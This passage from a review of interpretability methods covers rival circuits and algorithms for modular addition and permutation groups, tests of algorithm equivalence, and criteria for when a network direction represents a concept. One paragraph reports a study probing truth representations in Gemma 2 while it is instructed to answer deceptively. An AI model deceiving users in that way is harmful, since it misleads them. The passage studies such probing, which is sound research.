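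*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the settings much more widely. Mahale asked whether companies could use circuits to document how an AI system works, as European law may require, if two competent analysts might reach different conclusions. He combined published choices of method, metric, threshold and so on into 15,840 specifications, and applied them all to GPT-2 Small on the task with John and Mary. Fewer than half of the specifications produced a circuit that met their own threshold. Half of all pairs of these circuits overlapped by 4 per cent or less. The most common conclusion was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers, and the next most common was that it depends on a few, mainly in late layers.

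Unlike the circuits in Pythia, these also behaved differently. Pairs of circuits disagreed in about 40 per cent of cases, which is hardly better than chance. Two circuits that both reproduce what the model does must agree with each other, so many of Mahale's circuits must reproduce it badly. His results are therefore strong evidence that published settings don't lead to one answer, but only weak evidence that GPT-2 contains many equally good circuits. The circuits also ranged from ten edges to thousands. When he compared only circuits of equal size, and looked only at which layers were most important, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits of the same sizes.

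### Living with several explanations

Méloux and colleagues suggest that one way to respond to their results is to accept several explanations, as long as each helps us predict and control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but give the same predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly argues against looking for one true way of dividing a network into parts, because mechanisms exist at several levels and a description at one level needn't compete with one at another.

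This works well for coarser, finer and relabelled descriptions, but not for v1 and v2, which are at the same level. Someone who wants to control the output by changing a single neuron needs to know which neuron to change, and at least one of the two interpretations identifies the wrong one. So a practical standard also requires us to choose between explanations when they make different predictions about an intervention we care about.

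We could instead make the criteria stricter, for example by preferring the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that this still leaves more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise different account. They think it more promising to require a causal justification for everything an explanation leaves out. In the network with two identical neurons, that would rule out any account that mentions A and ignores B. The requirement is much harder to apply to a language model, where backup routes may matter only on certain inputs and nobody knows beforehand which interventions would reveal them. If several explanations still fit, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of only the one the method returned.

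Their remaining suggestion is to require several kinds of evidence, so that an explanation would have to pass tests at several levels. A framework that Martina Vilas and colleagues adapted from cognitive neuroscience does this. The requirement helps only if the tests can fail independently. For example, if a network already solves the task, low circuit error and high accuracy on the task are nearly the same evidence. An intervention on v2 adds new evidence, because an interpretation can predict every output correctly and still fail this test.

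## Deciding between rival algorithms: modular addition and group composition

Between 2023 and 2025, several teams reverse-engineered small networks trained on modular addition or group composition. The teams could read every weight and try every input, and each team's account passed its own tests, but they proposed different algorithms.

### The two tasks

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. The networks are usually trained with a prime number in place of 12, such as 59 or 113. They have to output the sum of two numbers, which they receive as arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input shows that 3 comes after 2.

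Group composition is a more general task than modular addition. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into another, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, and so do the ways of rearranging a row of objects. If we start with ABC and swap the first two letters, then the last two, we get BCA. If we do the swaps in the opposite order, we get CAB, so order matters in this group.

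The 120 rearrangements, or permutations, of five objects form the group S5. The network receives two permutations and must output the one that has the same effect as applying both, one after the other. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), for example, trains the network on 40 per cent of the 14,400 possible pairs and uses the remaining 8,640 to test whether it has learned the rule.

### Adding angles

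The first detailed account came from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add on a 113-hour clock. It first memorised its training pairs and learned to answer the others only much later. They concluded that it uses this algorithm:

1. Place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and store cos(wa) and sin(wa).
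2. Combine the two numbers with the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and the matching one for sin(w(a+b)).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the numbers 10 and 3 are at 300 and 90 degrees. These add up to 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1. With 113 hours and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is hardly different. The network avoids this problem by adding the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

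The evidence for this was extensive. Cosines at these five frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, a measure of prediction error. Removing everything except these frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. These results make it hard to doubt that the network works with angles, but none of the tests compared this algorithm with others that also work with angles.

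### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second algorithm that neural networks use for modular addition. They call it the pizza and the earlier one the clock. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle, but the pizza then takes the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles.

On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3, 0 + 4 and 6 + 10 all equal 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three midpoints are on one line through the centre, and every possible sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint of its two inputs. The region closest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, which give the algorithm its name.

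The two algorithms give an answer c these scores for each circle:

- clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 on a 12-hour clock, because their midpoint is the centre. With a prime number of hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult. The network compensates by using several circles, since pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

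Most of the earlier kinds of evidence would fit either algorithm, because both use circles, rely on a few frequencies and can get every answer right. Their output scores are also similar enough that the clock's formula, fitted to those of an exact pizza, explains 8/π², or about 81 per cent, of the variance. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a real pizza network to one circle at a time, the clock's formula explained about 75 per cent of the variance and the pizza's 99 per cent. A researcher who knew only the clock's formula might have taken the 75 per cent as evidence for the clock.

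Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish the algorithms. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how an output score responds to small changes in a's point and in b's point. In the pizza algorithm the responses are the same, because the score depends only on the midpoint of the two points. In the clock algorithm they usually differ, because it multiplies the coordinates of one point by those of the other. The second, distance irrelevance, is the variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the variation among all pairs. It is low for the pizza algorithm, where the score depends heavily on that difference.

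| | Transformer with constant attention | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Algorithm | pizza | clock |

An intervention supports the same conclusion. With only one circle left, the first network's accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b, while the second network's didn't depend on a − b.

Nanda and colleagues' original attribution still holds after this comparison. They measured the network's activations along ten directions and found that a single clock term explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance along each. If the network implemented the pizza algorithm exactly, that term would explain 81 per cent. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) uses the same readout to argue that an image-generating network adds by trigonometric identities.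 Such a result favours the clock over the pizza only if the term explains well over 81 per cent of the variance.

The clock and pizza algorithms do not explain every network. Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and network width, and found a fairly sharp boundary between clocks and pizzas, with possible hybrids between them. But only 34 per cent of their perfectly accurate one-layer transformers had circular embeddings by their strict standard, and the share fell to between 6 and 12 per cent among networks with two to four layers. They left the rest largely unexplained.

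### Multiplying matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a single algorithm for all groups. It relies on a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each group element a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For the hours on a clock, these can be rotation matrices, since multiplying two rotations adds their angles. One representation of S5 assigns +1 to permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Another, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices.

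In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. If c is the right answer, ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹) is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. For modular addition, the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the algorithm includes the clock as a special case.

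They supported this with the same kinds of evidence that Nanda and colleagues had used. In their main S5 network, the traces of two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the 120 output scores. The embeddings consisted almost entirely of the same two representations. The researchers could recover the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons almost exactly, and removing the standard representation's part of ρ(ab) made the network perform worse than guessing.

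### Matching cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and found no matrix multiplication except for the +1 and −1. They noticed that most neurons took only a few distinct values, which depended on cosets. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group under the same rule. Combining all its members with one fixed element gives a coset. For example, the 24 permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1 form a coset.

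In one of their examples, a neuron tests whether two permutations, done one after the other, move the object in place 5 to place 1. It adds one number for each permutation:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added if the first permutation moves the object from place 5 to here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Added if the second permutation moves the object from here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

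The numbers cancel exactly when both refer to the same place, which is when the object ends up in place 1. Otherwise the sum is positive or negative. The ReLU outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. Checking whether an object moves from one place to another for each of the 25 pairs of places identifies the combined permutation.

The earlier evidence also fits this account. Stander and colleagues argue that the network scores c by, in effect, counting the cosets that contain both c and the right answer. For cosets like the one in the example, this count is the number of places from which c and the right answer move an object to the same destination. The trace in the standard representation is always that number minus one, so the scores follow the traces even if the network never multiplies matrices. We would also expect to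 recover the matrices from the neurons, because the answers to the 25 questions are the entries of a 5 × 5 matrix that describes the combined permutation, and that matrix contains the standard representation. The dispute is therefore mainly about how the neurons compute this information.

Several findings favour the coset explanation. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on the permutations of five objects (S5) and 100 on the permutations of six (S6), and checked every neuron against every subgroup. More than 99 per cent of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them. Neurons for the same coset also had similar effects on the output (average correlation 0.81). For neurons that shared only a family of related subgroups, the correlation was about zero, even though they often belonged to the same representation. We wouldn't expect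 this difference if representations were the network's basic units.

Their interventions don't fully decide between the two algorithms. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 per cent. We would expect this if the neurons detect cancellation, but also if the network multiplies matrices, because (−A)(−B) = AB and (−A)B = −AB. A better test replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which allows a single neuron to detect every sum other than zero. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the loss fell, as the coset account predicts. Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm neither predicts this nor rules it out, because its three steps don't specify how neurons with ReLU would multiply matrices.

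### Proving a network's accuracy

We can find the accuracy of an S5 network by running it on all 14,400 pairs, without understanding how it works. A good explanation should reduce the computation needed. For instance, if a neuron's value is the same throughout a coset, we need to check only one member. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tests an explanation by writing a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. The program assumes the worst case for anything the explanation leaves open.

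The coset account gave only vacuous bounds, which guarantee nothing useful, while the paper's own account gave non-vacuous bounds for most of the networks. The paper's account combines representations and cosets through what it calls ρ-sets, finite sets of vectors that a representation's matrices only rearrange among themselves. In the standard representation of S5, for example, five vectors can stand for the five places. The permutations that leave one vector unchanged form a subgroup, and those that turn it into another particular vector form a coset, so the matrices and cosets describe the same structure.

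The proof replaces the network with an idealised version that follows the explanation exactly. This version is symmetrical enough that one run establishes its accuracy. The program then calculates the most the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. A pair of inputs counts as proved if the right answer's lead in the idealised version is larger than this maximum difference.

This test penalises omissions that other tests can miss, since an account may explain most of the variance and still leave out a small remainder that could change the answers. But a vacuous bound doesn't show that an account is false. The neurons may well respond to cosets, as Stander and colleagues found, even though this alone doesn't guarantee the right answer, and someone might still find a better way to use it in a proof. A different explanation might also lead to an equally good bound, so a good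 bound doesn't show that an account is unique.

### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of a single algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. On a 12-hour clock, the exact theorem lets us identify an hour from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. A remainder of 2 after division by 3 narrows the hour to 2, 5, 8 or 11, and a remainder of 1 after division by 4 narrows it to 1, 5 or 9, so the hour must be 5.

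Each of these lists is a coset. A prime number of hours can't be divided like this, but each frequency still favours an approximate coset, a set of answers that lie close together on its circle. Both the clock and pizza algorithms narrow down the answer by combining several such sets.

This account is consistent with all of Zhong and colleagues' measurements. A pizza network still responds symmetrically to its two inputs, unlike a clock network. The disagreement is about whether the way each frequency produces its scores is part of the algorithm or an implementation detail. Zhong and colleagues had already made a similar choice when they defined the pizza. The simplest way to find the right line is to take one absolute value for each possible answer, but trained networks rarely do this, and the circuits they use vary. They therefore identify a pizza by the extra factor in its scores, so the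 term covers a family of procedures.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks implement the same algorithm, rather than which algorithm a network implements. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

We can't list all of these networks, so their test uses samples. To compare networks M and N, we make a variant of M by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task, and we assume this preserves its algorithm. We then check whether M's hidden states are more similar to its variant's or to N's, measuring similarity by how well a linear map can turn one set of hidden states into the other. We repeat this many times, starting from both M and N. The score is 1 if the two outcomes are equally common and 0 if a network's own variant is always closer. This score separated sorting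 algorithms from counting algorithms in their permutation experiment.

Sun and Toneva also prove two bounds. They define the distance between two algorithms as the furthest that any implementation of one can be from the nearest implementation of the other. In simplified form, the bounds are:

- distance ≤ spread of the first + spread of the second + difference in hidden states + error terms
- distance ≥ (difference in hidden states − error terms) ÷ (1 + L)

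The spread of an algorithm is the greatest distance between any two of its implementations, and L measures how much a small change in a circuit can change the hidden states. If the hidden states differ enough, the second bound guarantees that the algorithms differ too. The first bound is less useful for abstract algorithms because they have many dissimilar implementations. Their spread is therefore large, and similar hidden states guarantee very little.

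They tried the test on the sentences about John and Mary, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them, which fits those studies. But the families also differ in training data and design, which could make their hidden states differ even if their algorithms were the same. The permutation experiment is better evidence because the experimenters knew which algorithm each variant implemented, and variants of the same algorithm had very different sizes and weights.

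They also compared GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction with its labelling of words as nouns, verbs and so on. The average score was 0.48, but it was clearly higher when the next token was a closing bracket or end-of-sentence punctuation, where the prediction plausibly depends more on grammar. This result is suggestive, but nobody knows the right answer in this case.

The test still requires us to decide how finely to distinguish algorithms, since a description can be anything from a bare list of answers to the full network. Sun and Toneva note that the changes we make when generating variants determine the level at which we compare algorithms. If we allowed changes that turn a clock into a pizza, for example, the test would have to treat the two as one algorithm.

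### Approximate homomorphisms between transducers

A natural level of description would help, such as a simplest system that every system with the same behaviour maps onto. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) examines when such a system exists. A transducer is a system with hidden states that receives inputs and produces outputs, possibly at random. For example, a transducer that alternates between two states and one that cycles through four could both output 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Mapping the first and third states of the cycle to one state of the smaller transducer, and the second and fourth to the other, gives an exact homomorphism.

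Cifuentes also allows for near matches. In an ε-homomorphism, the probabilities of the starting state, and those of the next state and output, may differ by at most ε. If one system maps onto a second with error ε₁, and the second onto a third with error ε₂, then the first maps onto the third with error at most ε₁ + ε₂. But a small error at each step can lead to completely different outputs in the long run.

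Whether a common simplest system exists depends on the kind of transducer:

- For transducers in general, it may not exist. Cifuentes gives a behaviour for which no implementation can serve as a common target for all the others, even if we allow any error below 1, the maximum.
- Linear transducers have vectors as states and update them with linear maps. Each behaviour has a smallest linear transducer, which is unique up to an invertible linear change of coordinates. If this transducer has finitely many dimensions, the smallest ones for all sufficiently similar behaviours map onto it, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour.
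- In predictive transducers, the hidden state contains no information about the future beyond what past inputs and outputs already provide. Each behaviour has a simplest predictive transducer, but two almost identical behaviours can have very different ones if they diverge after some very unlikely history. The simplest transducers are sure to be similar only if the behaviours stay close after every possible history.

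The result for linear transducers is the kind of uniqueness theorem that measurement theorists look for, with linear changes of coordinates as the admissible transformations. It remains approximately true when the behaviours differ slightly, which matters because no two trained networks behave identically. But it applies only if we describe systems as linear transducers, and Cifuentes assumes rather than proves that networks contain such structures. It also wouldn't help us choose between the clock and pizza algorithms, because the theorems start from behaviour and both algorithms give the same sums.

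### Disputes about the network and disputes about grain

As with rival circuits, a dispute is about the network if the two sides predict different results for some experiment. For a particular network, "clock" and "pizza" lead to different predictions about gradients and about which sums the network gets wrong when only one circle is left. Whether neurons multiply matrices or match cosets is also a question about the network, although researchers could settle it more firmly if they specified how ReLU neurons would do the multiplication. But people can agree on the result of every experiment and still disagree about whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm or two, because they disagree about how finely to distinguish algorithms.

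A claim that a network implements an algorithm can be true at one level of detail and false at another. Chughtai and colleagues wrote that all their networks implement the matrix algorithm. Stander and colleagues' results support this claim if it means that the networks score answers roughly by the traces of certain matrices, but count against it if it means that the neurons multiply those matrices.

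How finely we should distinguish algorithms depends on what we want to predict. To predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, we need to distinguish clocks from pizzas, because nearly opposite numbers are a special problem only for the pizza. We don't need that distinction to explain why one frequency isn't enough to identify the answer reliably.

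## What it takes for a direction to represent a concept

A claim that a direction represents a concept often involves only one variable, such as whether a statement is true. This makes it easier to satisfy by accident than a claim about an algorithm, which has to fit several variables and the steps that connect them. The weakest criterion requires only that a probe can predict the concept from the hidden state. This isn't enough, because the probe may learn the task itself, and the network may never use the information the probe finds.

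### Probes that learn the task themselves

A powerful probe, like a flexible alignment map, can memorise almost any labels we give it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45. A word keeps its random label wherever it appears, so a probe can only learn these labels by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

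| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The larger probe is no better on the real task, and it could have achieved most of its score by memorising words. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but it was more selective on the second.

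*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that these control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random label never changes, so a probe can learn the control task purely by memorising. Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the shortcut they want to rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a hidden state's position in the model's written reasoning helps predict its label. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, since position can't distinguish between those states. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

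### A floor and a ceiling

A concept may also be easy to predict from the input without any model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score we could get from some simple part of the input, which we choose in advance. The ceiling is the best score we could get from the whole input. The probe recovers this share of the gap:

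share recovered = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested the method on small transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, a transformer has to consider the error that each study reports and also infer how much the true effect varies between studies. The probe predicted the studies' total precision, and the floor used only the reported errors. These are the scores on data like the training data and on data where the reported errors matter more:

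| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe score | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| like the training data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| shifted | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

For the first row, the calculation is 0.63 ÷ 0.81 = 0.78. On the shifted data, the probe's raw score falls by more than a third, but the ceiling falls too, and the probe recovers about the same share of the gap. The raw score falls because the new data contain less information about precision, so the drop isn't evidence that the network represents precision less well there.

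Garg also re-examined some well-known claims about language models, using floors based only on the text or the list of moves. Some of these claims hold up much better than others:

- Probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status were 94 to 98 per cent accurate. A simple classifier that saw only the text of the conversations scored 92 to 98 per cent.
- For the model trained on Othello, a floor that records who placed each disc but ignores later flips is 80 per cent accurate. The linear probe for black and white pieces scored only 74 per cent. The probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99 per cent, against a floor of 81.
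- A probe for truth that learned from statements comparing numbers was 97 per cent accurate on statements about Spanish translations. A classifier that saw only the wording did no better than chance.

A score near the floor doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. The conversations were role-plays meant to reveal the user's attributes, so these would be evident from the text whether or not the model represented them. A score far above the floor is good evidence that the model has computed something, but it doesn't show that it uses the result.

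### Readable but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with this task because it never varied. Yet a probe could distinguish past from present in other sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on a mixture of tenses. Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In a related experiment, random initial word vectors reduced the probe's accuracy from about 82 to 61 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

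A model can also fail to use information that would have helped it. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer found the right answer in 73.9 per cent of the cases the model got wrong.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when hidden states represent a property:

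- **Information:** the hidden states carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a hidden state can get the property wrong.

Harding takes these from the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks for a theory rather than a complete definition. Harding's main contribution is to turn each one into an experiment.

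We test for information by training a probe and checking it on new inputs. We test for use by changing the hidden state so that it carries less information about the property, and seeing whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows how later layers extract the property, so Harding treats successful probes as stand-ins for those layers. The change has to make the predictions of every plausible probe for the property less certain, while leaving probes for other properties almost unaffected.

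The output also has to get worse in the way we expect. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If removing information about singular and plural makes the two words equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, we have probably damaged something else.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced an early version of this test. It removes the directions a linear probe uses, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until linear probes fail. Harding points out that a non-linear probe may still succeed, so the network may still have access to the property. The removal may also destroy information about other properties. Either problem can lead to a wrong conclusion about whether the network uses the property.

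Sutter and colleagues imagined adding an extra gender neuron to a language model. The neuron meets the information criterion because a probe can read gender from it perfectly. It fails the use criterion because it has no outgoing connections, so removing the information doesn't affect the model's output. The networks trained on the past tense are a less clear example, because Harding measures information over the task's own inputs, and a network can't carry information about tense if tense never varies across those inputs.

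Cases in real models are rarely this clear. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested Pythia models of six sizes at eight stages of training. A linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from step 1,000 onwards. Yet pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction had no clear effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage. This is only weak evidence that the models don't use the variable, because the best direction for reading it may not be the one that later layers respond to. A variable that is readable so early in training may also be easy to read from the input itself, and comparing the probe with a baseline would show whether it is.

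Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma 2, a language model instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed 13 to 27 per cent of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on the number of features. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. In a test on separate statements, the gap was narrower, at 12 per cent against 8.5. The probe's direction therefore seems to combine information the model relies on heavily with information it uses only a little.

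To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we change the hidden state until the probes for parts of speech predict "noun", again leaving other properties alone. If the explanation is right, BERT should then judge the sentence more likely to be grammatical. Copying in a hidden state from a different sentence would be a weaker test, because we would have to assume that BERT represents that sentence correctly.

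### Two other lists of conditions

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must become active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Freiesleben concludes that the evidence for concepts in single neurons is very weak, because neurons often respond only weakly to the concept and don't play its role in the prediction.

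These conditions are close to Harding's information and use, but they don't require the part to ignore everything else. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, deal with this more fully. They imagine someone deciding whether to eat an apple, and ask whether a response r in the person's brain represents the apple's ripeness, s. They distinguish four relations:

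- Sensitivity is how well we can infer ripeness from the response: I(s; r) ÷ H(s).
- Specificity is how much of the variation in the response ripeness explains: I(s; r) ÷ H(r).
- Invariance is how little the response depends on some other feature n, such as the colour of the packaging, once we know the ripeness: 1 − I(n; r | s) ÷ H(r | s).
- Functionality is whether later processing uses the response as information about ripeness. This is a causal question, so correlations can't settle it.

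Here H measures uncertainty in bits, I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose the response has four equally likely values, one for each combination of ripeness (ripe or unripe) and packaging color (red or green). It then has 2 bits of uncertainty, 1 of which concerns ripeness. Its sensitivity is 1 ÷ 1 = 1, its specificity is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, and its invariance is 1 − 1 ÷ 1 = 0.

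A whole hidden state mixes many features together. A single direction can be much more specific if the value along it changes with, for example, an apple's ripeness and little else. This specificity is one reason to attribute a concept to a direction instead of a whole layer. How specific a direction appears still depends on which other features we consider. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red, a response to redness will look like a response to ripeness.

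The three accounts line up roughly like this:

| Harding | Freiesleben | Pohl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| information | activity when the concept is present | sensitivity |
| controls for other properties when testing use | – | specificity and invariance |
| use | role in the prediction | functionality |
| misrepresentation | – | – |

### Relations that mirror a domain

Some concepts belong to a domain whose members are related to each other, as cities are by distance. According to one theory, a system represents such a domain if relations among the system's states mirror relations among the domain's members, as distances between dots on a map mirror distances between cities. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga defines this mirroring as a homomorphism from the system's states to the members of the domain.

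Such a correspondence is very easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. If a set has enough members, we can define relations on it with whatever structure we like, so if we know only that it has some structure, we learn only about its size.

For example, suppose an untrained network has different hidden states for the words "mouse", "dog" and "elephant". We list three ordered pairs of states: (elephant, dog), (elephant, mouse) and (dog, mouse). The relation "this pair is on our list" then mirrors "larger than" perfectly, although the network has learned nothing about animals. We could do the same for any other ordering of the animals, such as by speed or price.

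The usual reply is that the system must also exploit the correspondence. Artiga shows that exploiting a correspondence can mean several things. Some crickets have cells that detect the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose one of these cells fires 50 times faster when there is ultrasound, and that ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary noise. A relation between the cell's two states then mirrors a relation between two sounds, and the cell helps the cricket escape. But the cricket would escape just as well if the ratio of the firing rates were 100 instead of 50, so it uses each state separately but not the relation between them.

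One test is to weaken the correspondence between the relations, while keeping each state tied to the right thing, and see whether the system does its task less well. Even the primary visual cortex might fail this test. Its neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, but this layout may only save energy by keeping connections short.

According to Artiga, the philosopher Nicholas Shea also requires some component of the system to be causally sensitive to the relation between the states. One hypothesis about vision is that cells for "yellow" and "round" fire at the same time when one object is both, and that other cells detect this synchrony. If so, the brain exploits the relation "fires at the same time as". Our list of animal pairs fails Shea's requirement because nothing in the network responds to whether a pair is on the list.

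In the bracket illustration, the relations that later layers responded to likewise determined whether a direction gave an ordinal or an interval scale. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel ranks representations by the operations that the brain performs on them. With the poorest kind, which he calls nominal, the brain uses only sameness and difference. Both measurement theory and Shea's requirement answer Newman's objection by restricting which relations count before we look for a match.

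Requiring that a system exploit a structure doesn't determine which domain the system represents. If later layers use only the order of five states, that order matches five temperatures as well as it matches five heights. To choose between them, we also need to know which inputs produce the states. Artiga also worries that if we add enough conditions on how a system exploits a structure, they may explain more than the structure does.

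Probes can recover the coordinates of places from the hidden states of Llama 2. Garg finds that they close 63 to 77 per cent of the gap above a baseline based on the spelling of the place names, though for places within New York City they do no better than the baseline. This shows that the hidden states contain the information for a map, but not that the model uses the distances. To test whether it does, an experimenter could distort the distances between cities in the hidden states while keeping each city identifiable, then check whether the model gets worse at picking which of two cities is nearer to a third.

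### How a representation can be wrong

If a direction represents whatever it correlates with, it can never misrepresent anything. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about philosophy and interpretability, raises this problem using the classic example of someone who sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. An image classifier might have a direction with a high value for horses, but also for cows at night. If correlation determines what the direction represents, it represents "horse, or cow at night". A cow at night fits that description, so the classifier has made no mistake. The same reasoning turns every other apparent mistake into part of the concept.

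A researcher who looks for a direction that is active only for horses might reject the right one, or conclude that it mixes several concepts, when the network is mistaking other things for horses.

Harding's experiment doesn't solve this problem by itself. The network discussed earlier treats a pentagon followed by a hexagon as a matching pair. If we replace its activations for B2 with those from a pair whose shapes differ, its answer becomes correct, so by Harding's test it misrepresented the original pair. But the rival account, which builds this exception into the meaning of B2, predicts the same result. We regard the change as a correction only because the two shapes count as different in the task.

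Harding accepts that representation is relative to a task the researcher specifies. This works well when the training data include correct labels. But it also means that the network is wrong only by a standard we chose. The dialogue compares the network's error to a false sentence in Wikipedia, which is false only because of how people read it.

Many philosophers look for a standard that doesn't depend on an observer, and they often appeal to functions. According to Ruth Millikan, the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise, since pumping helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. A heart that stops has failed because its function is still to pump. Similarly, a direction might have the function of indicating horses if training shaped it to do so, and it could keep that function even if it sometimes responds to a cow.

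This approach requires us to study how the network was trained, and it implies that two networks with identical weights but different histories could represent different things. Training may also fail to determine a direction's function. If the training images included no cows at night, representing "horse" and representing "horse, or cow at night" would have been equally useful. Language models raise further difficulties. Harding notes that they go through several stages of training with different objectives. In addition, their main objective is to predict text, some of which is false.

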